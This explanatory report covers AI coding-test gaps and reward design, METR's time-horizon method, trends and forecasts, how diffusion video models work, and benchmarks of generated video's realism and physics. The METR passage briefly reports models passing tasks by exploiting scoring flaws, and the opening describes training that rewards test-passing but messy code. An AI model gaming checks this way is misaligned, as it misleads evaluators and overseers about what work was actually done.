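A likely cause of all these gaps is that tests cover only part of what a maintainer wants. They check that certain inputs produce the right outputs, but usually not whether the next programmer can understand the code, whether it duplicates code already in the project, or whether it resists an attack that nobody thought to test.

This matters for training as well as measurement. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a coding problem during reinforcement learning. Two are clean and correct, one passes the tests but is messy, and one fails. If the reward depends only on passing, all three passing solutions get the same advantage, so training reinforces the messy one as strongly as the clean ones. If messy solutions pass slightly more often, for example because they add code for every case that a hidden test might cover, training will favour them. Training would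 likewise reinforce a login page that passes its tests but has a security flaw.

Developers don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem comes from rewards like this. Some of it must come from missing information. A maintainer knows conventions the project never wrote down, and a model can only guess at them. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults it found. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the Main set, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI didn't publish a score without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

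Developers can also reward more of what maintainers want, and could use several of FrontierCode's checks to do so. One runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't have detected the bug. Another checks that the agent changed only the files it needed to. Both are automatic and hard to satisfy with code that merely looks good. For readability and design, Lu and colleagues use a language model as the reviewer. Training on its scores would have the usual weakness of a learned reward.

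## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Scores from different coding benchmarks can't be joined into one long record, and most benchmarks become useless within a few years. METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI-written code, tracks progress by the time a skilled person needs for a task, a unit that stays the same from test to test. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five.

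METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It argued that agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. If so, a task's length should predict fairly well whether a model can complete it, and METR found that it did.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

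### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times paid professionals on the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

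Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the runs, but models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (ln h − ln t)))

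P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people a time t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fit finds the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, P is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^b to 1, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

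In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Suppose the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^b = 4 and b is about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 26% of eight-hour tasks. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which requires tasks about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly half a minute.

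The half-minute figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If GPT-5 instead had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, a curve with the same 50% point would reach 99% at two minutes, four times as long. That curve is probably the worse description, because it puts the 80% point at 44 minutes, well above METR's 25. But data near 50% are weak evidence about what happens near 99%.

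METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take. Broken tasks would also matter far more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of some error, even a perfect model would score only 98%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

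The 50% figure also hides much variation between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, only about 3% of these tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. Something other than length must therefore decide most outcomes, and rerunning GPT-5 on a task it has failed several times will often waste money.

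### From two seconds to a work week

The table shows the 50% horizons of some leading models. The figure for GPT-2 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, and predate METR's March correction to its fitting method.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
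|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
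| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | |

The last figure comes from METR's November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the series with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the result for Astra, citing The Information.

GPT-5 is listed in the table at 3.6 hours, although METR first measured 2.3. The model was the same, but in January METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, repaired or removed some of the old ones, and switched to different testing software. The new estimate is within the old confidence interval, which shows how wide those intervals are.

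The record-setting models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so METR summarises their progress with a doubling time. It originally estimated about seven months for 2019 to 2025. After the January revision, the usual figure became about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

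The drop from seven months to four comes from measuring a shorter period and using new tasks, not from a sudden speed-up in late 2025. METR's revised doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. The four-month figure (131 days) covers only models released since 2023, and for models since 2024 the doubling time was 89 days. With the old tasks, the figure for models since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated task length for GPT-4 and raised it for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. Both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later years, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size depends on which tasks METR includes.

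### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up. She saw a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be longer than about 40 hours.

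Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice the previous record. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the horizon by then was over 100 hours.

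If a work week means about 40 hours, Astra had reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast by September. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December. So the January forecast was too low, and the March forecast may turn out somewhat high. METR's new tasks also make the comparison rough.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the midpoint of a model's curve only if the model fails some tasks. When a model passes nearly all of them, the results fit many curves, some with horizons far beyond the longest task. This is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is more than five times its estimate, while GPT-4's was about twice its estimate.

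The January set had 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, up from 14. Newer models' scores depend on these long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 did sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

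One way around the shortage is to use tasks that have no pass mark. METR's evaluations of newer models include a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Comparing speeds can separate two models that would both pass an ordinary test. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", largely because of the model's result in the speedrun.

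A more basic problem is that a longer task may not really be a single task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Cotra argues that long software projects are often a bit like this. A team can divide a month-long project, with one person building an online shop's checkout page and another its stock records, and larger projects usually need such a division. But several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what someone learned from the last.

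If projects could always be divided, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Fable 5.2 divided work on an operating system among as many as 1,000 agents, which suggests that this can work for some software. Cotra doubts that it will always work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need.

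### What the human times leave out

The people METR hires come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might need half an hour for what METR counts as a two-hour task. METR says its times are probably too long for this reason, so an eight-hour horizon is less than a day's work for an experienced employee.

Leaving out failed attempts biases the estimates in the opposite direction. METR's average includes only people who finish, so if two people finish a task in an hour and a third gives up after six, the task looks easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

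The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, as expected for errors that affect all tasks equally. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more worrying. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

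Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption in METR's formula that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, Fithian estimated how hard each length of task is for AI without making that assumption. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

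GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so some of the growth between them probably required less improvement than the chart suggests. This can't explain the growth since then, because every later record is well above 30 minutes, where Fithian's line is close to straight.

### Tidy tasks and everyday work

METR warns against reading its chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, which is how people share it online, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

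The tasks are also unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a program can mark. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result, as the maintainers did when they rejected working code.

Some AI companies have begun to publish horizons for work that their employees give to models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with METR horizons that he estimated for the same models from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the same method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate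 of about 12 minutes for real work at the company.

Part of the gap could come from tasks that nobody could have completed, such as a request that depends on missing data. With GPT-5's curve, making 10% of tasks impossible would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 11, because the model would need an 89% success rate on the remaining tasks. If 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. Naam also had to infer METR's figures from another index, which adds error.

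Still, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models, which do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original set. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. If real work were harder by a constant factor, its horizon would be shorter but would double just as often. From June to October, however, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but more data like it could show that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to everyday work.

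### Tests of judgment

Another explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on a fourth, a machine-learning test without outside tools, but had too little early data to rule one out.

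METR's November update therefore included work that takes judgment, chosen because it matters for AI research. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is hard to reduce to a checklist because a good evaluation has to measure something people care about, give a result that isn't obvious in advance, and be hard to pass by a trick. According to Newsroom America, which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

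In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings for this kind of test, which METR (2026) also used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Models are trained on a great deal of philosophy, and recognising a weak argument is a different skill from knowing the standard ones, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason they did worse.

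Reports of the results draw different conclusions. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design could meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use, so this rating doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that none was useful, but it does suggest that models are improving at the task.

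It is much harder to say how fast the models are improving. Two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time, and "borderline" could mean that models will soon be good at this or that the last part will take years. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's use of more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and two experts may disagree about whether it is any good, whereas a program can mark a thousand coding runs in a day.

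## How video is generated and how it improved

Progress in video is easy to see, although a program can't mark a video right or wrong as it can mark code. In 2022 the best systems turned a line of text into a silent clip of a few seconds, in which people and objects warped as they moved. By late 2026 several systems could make 30 seconds of video with speech from one request. Most systems with public designs use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clip is left.

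### From noise to a clip

Raw video contains too many numbers to process directly, so the first step is compression. Wan 2.1 is a good example because Alibaba published its design and weights in 2025. A five-second clip has 81 frames of 832 × 480 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 97 million numbers. One network, the encoder, compresses these to about 2.1 million, and another, the decoder, turns them back into video. Developers train the pair to reproduce real clips as closely as possible.

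Software then cuts the compressed clip into 32,760 patches. Each covers a small area of the picture over a few frames, so it has a position in both space and time. These space-time patches serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model.

To make training examples, software takes the compressed version of a real clip, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The value of aₜ falls from nearly 1, where almost nothing but the clip is left, to nearly 0, where almost everything is noise. Suppose one number in the compressed clip is 0.8, its noise is −1.2 and aₜ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 1.2, or about −0.64. A transformer receives the noisy clip, the noise level t and a caption c, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average squared error:

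L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the prediction of a network with weights θ, and E is the average over many clips, noise levels and samples of noise. In the example, predicting −1.0 instead of −1.2 adds a squared error of 0.04. With the correct noise, simple arithmetic recovers the original 0.8. Wan 2.1 uses a closely related method, flow matching, which takes a weighted average of the clip and the noise and trains the network to predict the difference between them.

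To generate a new clip, software fills all the patches with pure noise and runs the transformer. A single pass would produce a blur, because many clips are compatible with the same noise and the prediction with the lowest squared error is roughly their average. The software therefore removes only part of the predicted noise and runs the transformer again on the slightly clearer result, repeating this for perhaps 50 steps. Layout and large movements settle first, and fine texture comes last. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

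The prompt steers every step. A text encoder converts it into lists of numbers, and the patches draw on these through attention. Developers also hide the caption from the network for some training clips, so that it learns to predict noise without one. During generation, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

If the network predicts 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance strength w of 5 gives 1.3. Stronger guidance makes clips match the prompt more closely, but they become less varied and often look garish.

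### Why the frames are generated together

Suppose the prompt asks for a dog with a collar. A system that generated each frame separately might make the collar red in one frame and orange in the next, since both fit the prompt. Generating each frame from the one before would reduce these changes, but small errors would build up. And if the dog walked behind a tree, the latest frame would no longer show what the dog looked like.

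A video transformer avoids much of this by working on all the frames at once. Unlike a token in a language model, a video patch can usually draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. The model forms the collar in the first second and the last second together, over the same 50 steps. When the tree hides the dog, the patches from before and after still influence each other.

Some earlier systems generated a few widely spaced frames and had other models fill in the rest. Omer Bar-Tal and colleagues at Google argued in 2024 that this makes fast, repeated motion ambiguous, because a walker's legs could move in several ways between two distant frames. Their model, Lumiere, generated all 80 frames of a five-second clip in one pass.

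This takes a lot of computation. If each of 32,760 patches attends to all the others, the network scores about 1.1 billion pairs in every layer, at every step. A clip six times as long has 36 times as many pairs. Developers have ways to reduce the computation, but it helps explain why clips are still so short. Products make longer videos by extending a finished clip from where it ended, which brings back some of the risk of drift.

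### Diffusion and language models

A diffusion model adjusts the continuous numbers for a whole video clip at once and can revise any of them until the last step, while a language model adds one token at a time and can't change it afterward. Generating a five-second video takes about 100 passes of the whole clip through the network, because each of the 50 steps runs once with the prompt and once without.

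The two kinds of model can still work together. The simplest way is to have a language model rewrite the user's request as a detailed description, which OpenAI did for Sora in 2024. That same year, Meta combined the two more closely in Transfusion, a research model in which one transformer learned both to predict the next token in text and to remove noise from images.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes a transformer that takes in text, images, audio and video, and combines Gemini with Google's generative media models. The document does not specify whether the video part uses diffusion. The main benefit for users is that they can edit by conversation, asking for one change after another without starting over.

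### From two seconds to thirty

Google's Imagen Video, announced in October 2022, used a chain of seven diffusion models. The first made 16 frames of only 40 × 24 pixels, and the others added frames and detail. Google didn't release it. ModelScope, released to the public in March 2023, produced two-second clips. Someone used it to make a video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, in which his face and the pasta melted into each other. People have since tested new models by having them generate similar scenes.

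| System | Date | Longest single clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen Video | October 2022 | 5.3 seconds | 1280 × 768 | No |
| ModelScope | March 2023 | 2 seconds | 256 × 256 | No |
| Sora | February 2024 | 1 minute, in demonstrations | Up to 1080p | No |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 720p or 1080p | Yes |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | 10 seconds at launch, later 25 | 720p, higher in the Pro version | Yes |
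| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 480p or 720p | Yes |
| Wan 3.0 | August 2026 | 30 seconds | 480p to 1080p | Yes |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | October 2026 | 16 seconds | 2K and 4K optional | Accepts reference audio |
| Kling 4.0 | October 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p and 4K in HDR announced | Yes, stereo |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | 720p, upscaled to 4K | Yes |

Sora combined compression, space-time patches and a diffusion transformer at a much larger scale. In OpenAI's examples from a single prompt, a dog in the snow went from a smear to a convincing animal as training compute rose 32-fold. Sora could also animate a still image or extend an existing video. But OpenAI selected the famous one-minute clips, and it limited videos to 20 seconds when it opened Sora to the public in December 2024. The later drop in the table's length column therefore isn't really a step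 backwards.

Google's Veo 3 added speech, sound effects and background sound. It compresses the soundtrack as well as the picture and removes noise from both together, so a voice can match the speaker's lips. OpenAI's Sora 2 also had sound, and it let people put their own face and voice into a clip. OpenAI was preparing to shut Sora down when ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut in 2026, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

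Most of the progress since then has been in length and control. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) reports that Seedance 2.5 extended the length of a single clip from 15 to 30 seconds. Users can supply up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references, for example to set the appearance of each musician in an orchestra. They can also request a change between two timestamps, or supply a plain 3D animation to fix the positions and the camera's path. AdGreetz, a vendor that cites ByteDance's documentation, lists only 480p and 720p resolution.

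Alibaba's Wan 3.0 can also generate 30-second videos, and it accepts documents such as PDFs and slides as input, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026). It costs 0.3 yuan per second of video at 480p, 0.6 at 720p and 1.2 at 1080p. The price is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, which slightly more than doubles at each step.

*可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026) reports that Kling 4.0 accepts 15 references and up to ten keyframes, which are images that fix how the scene should look at chosen moments. Users can extend a clip to two minutes. Kling's own description, which 杨 (2026) reprinted in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR*, also lists stereo sound and better lip-syncing. Vidu Q4 Preview takes up to 15 reference images and three audio clips, according to 爱范儿's *我用Vidu Q4 Preview把奥特曼和Dario凑成男团，跳起了APT* (2026).

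Google's newest model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, lagged behind in clip length but improved on its predecessor. Nangia (2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The previous version was limited to 10-second clips (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Users can extend a clip to 30 seconds, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a listing based on Google's documentation.

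A video labeled "4K" may be native, meaning it was generated at that resolution, or upscaled, meaning software enlarged a smaller video and filled in plausible detail. Kling AI (2026) advertises native 4K for its earlier Kling 3.0 series, while Google labels its 1080p and 4K output for Omni 1.1 as upscaled. Upscaling can sharpen a face, but it doesn't correct errors in how a person walks. According to TrustList, a second of Omni 1.2 video costs about 7 cents at 720p and 21 cents at 4K, which has nine times as many pixels.

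### How researchers score a clip

The oldest common measure of generated video is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise human actions converts every clip into a list of several hundred numbers. For each set, software calculates the average list, μ, and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together. Then

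FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r marks the real clips, g the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. Lower is better. If each clip had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Averages of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 4 + 1 = 5.

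The second part penalises a model that makes the same good clip every time. But FVD can't score a single clip and doesn't check whether it matches the prompt. Songwei Ge and colleagues also found in 2024 that FVD responds much more to how individual frames look than to unnatural movement. This is probably because a network can recognise many actions from one frame (a person in a pool is probably swimming), so it can learn to do this without representing much about how people move.

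VBench, published by Ziqi Huang and colleagues in 2023, replaces the single score with 16. Seven rate the video itself, including whether the subject stays the same, whether the picture flickers and how smooth the motion is. The other nine rate how well the video matches the prompt, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions. To test smoothness, software removes every second frame, has another model fill the gaps, and compares that model's frames with the ones removed. A frozen picture would score very well on consistency and flicker, so VBench also measures how much movement the video contains.

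These separate scores can show a developer what to improve, but they can all be high for a clip that is plainly wrong. For example, a ball that rolls smoothly uphill keeps its shape and colour, doesn't flicker and may match the prompt. In 2025, VBench-2.0 added tests of physics and common sense, which the original had largely left out.

Arena ranks video models on leaderboards based on people's blind votes, as it does chatbots. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on two of these leaderboards at its launch, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. Voters notice things that no formula measures, such as wooden acting. But they choose the clip they like better, so they may well prefer a beautiful shot with an impossible movement to a dull shot with realistic movement.

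A single rating also doesn't show what each model is good at. In DoNews' own informal comparison of four models, which did not include Omni, Wan 3.0 was best at copying uploaded props but failed a test with swinging steel balls, while Kling 4.0 did the reverse. An advertiser who needs an exact copy of a product would therefore do better with a different model than a teacher who needs a correct physics demonstration.

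### Can viewers still tell?

People already had trouble telling Sora's first clips from filmed video. In March 2024 the polling firm HarrisX showed more than 1,000 American adults eight videos, four made by Sora and four filmed, and asked which were which. Most respondents were wrong about five of the eight. However, the Sora clips came from OpenAI's hand-picked showcase, so the survey tested Sora's best output rather than what a user would typically get.

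Runway, a company that makes video models, published a larger test in early 2026. It took the first frame of real videos and had its Gen-4.5 model generate a five-second continuation of each. About 1,000 people watched 20 clips, some real and some generated, and judged which were which. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with human faces and actions than with animals and buildings, where they were right slightly less than half the time.

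Runway's headline claim was that over 90% of participants couldn't reliably tell the difference, because only 9.5% got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. This overstates the result. Someone who can spot the difference 65% of the time would reach 15 in only about a quarter of such tests, so 20 clips are too few to identify moderately skilled viewers. The 9.5% may not be especially skilled either. If every participant had the same 57% chance on each clip, about 8% would get 15 or more by luck. The average score of 57% is more informative, and it is low enough to show that most people found few useful clues. Runway was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result.

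Careful viewers can do considerably better. In 2025, Jiaqi Wang and colleagues tested people and AI models on ASMR videos, which combine close-ups of actions such as cutting soap with quiet, detailed sounds. Human experts told real videos from generated ones 81% of the time. The best-scoring AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 56% on clips from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. The two studies used different viewers, video models and clip lengths, so the difference in human scores doesn't show that ASMR is easier to judge.

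These studies all predate the systems of late 2026, which have probably made fakes harder to spot. Participants had also been told to look for fakes, which hardly anyone does while scrolling through a feed. Google adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect, to Omni's videos. The watermark helps identify Google's clips, but a video without it could still come from another company's model.

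## Where generated video goes wrong

Generated clips are often hard to tell from filmed ones, but many contain errors. Objects break physical laws, faces change between shots, text turns to gibberish, extra objects appear, and people do something other than what the prompt describes.

### Comparing generated clips with real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They gave video models the start of each experiment, as three seconds of film for some models and a single frame for others, and compared the next five seconds of generated video with what really happened. Most models also received a description that didn't reveal the outcome.

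The Physics-IQ test mainly measures whether movement happens in the right places, at the right times and in the right amounts. To compare places, software marks every pixel that changes during the real video and during the generated one, then divides the number marked in both by the number marked in either. If the real and the generated movement each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the result is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Two takes of the same real experiment average only 0.68, because dominoes, for example, fall slightly differently each time. The final score therefore sets the agreement between two real takes at 100.

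The best model scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, although its clips looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated clip from a pair, it identified Sora's 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Motamed and colleagues concluded that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, but they tested only eight versions of models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which violated the prompts but isn't a physics error. Other failures were clearly physical, such as a clip from Runway's Gen 3 in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

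*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the test's 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of the filmed clips contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed, so a model could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. On the corrected test, six newer models scored between 25 and 35.

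These scores use a new formula, so they can't be compared with the 29.5. But Rädsch and colleagues also ran the original test, on which Alibaba's Wan 2.2 scored 35.4. The previous best for a model that starts from a single image was 22.8.

Sora 2 scored even higher at first, at 42.8 in October 2025, but only 12.7 on the same prompts in April 2026. The October score comes from one run, but repeated runs in April differed by only about a point, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop. Clearer prompts, which included a fuller description of a fixed camera, doubled the April score to 25.3. Much of the drop may therefore come from unwanted camera movement, which changes nearly every pixel and spoils the comparison.

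For *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025), people rated generated clips of 197 kinds of action, such as juggling or throwing a frisbee. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and, without seeing the prompt, from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility. A clip passed if it scored at least 4 on both. The best model, Wan 2.1, passed 32.6% of the time, and 22% on a harder set of 60 actions. Some clips failed only because they didn't match the prompt, so the failure rate overstates how often clips had serious physical errors. Models had the most trouble with the conservation of mass and momentum. In one clip, a frisbee rises from the ground before a hand touches it.

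### Measuring physical laws directly

A newer exam, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tests video models without filmed experiments or human judges. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed its 40 tasks for the company Einsia AI, each with a starting image and a prompt. Eight models made four clips per task, 1,280 in all. Software tracked the objects and checked whether they obeyed a known relationship. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should reach a height one quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. The software can measure this ratio in pixels, without knowing the ball's real size or speed.

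Most measurements get a score of

s = 100 / (1 + |e|/a)

where e is the relative error and a sets how strict the marking is. For two pendulums of different lengths, a is 0.2, so an error of 20% in the expected relationship scores 50 and an error of 40% scores 33.

Physics makes up 85% of a clip's total score, and consistency makes up the other 15%. Consistency means that the objects and events stay visible and continuous, and a language model rates it from 0 to 100. Physics counts only if consistency is at least 80. For example, a clip with 100 for consistency and 60 for physics scores 66, while a clip with 60 for consistency scores 9, however good its physics.

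ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.8, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9. None of the other six scored above 42.5. The exam didn't include models from Google, OpenAI or Kuaishou, the maker of Kling, so another model might have done better. The averages also don't show how widely scores varied between tasks.

| Task | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
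| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at the same height in each | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 |
| Light on a mirror | The ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice melts | The water level stays the same | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | The ball speeds up steadily | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Two equal balls collide | Total momentum stays the same | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 |
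| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | The water level falls | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Free fall is the clearest case of generated video that looks fine but gets the physics wrong. Averaged over all eight models, free-fall clips scored 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026). In its examples from Seedance and Wan, the ball falls at a nearly constant speed, which few viewers would notice in a short clip. A real ball speeds up as it falls, so it covers only a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time, compared with half at constant speed.

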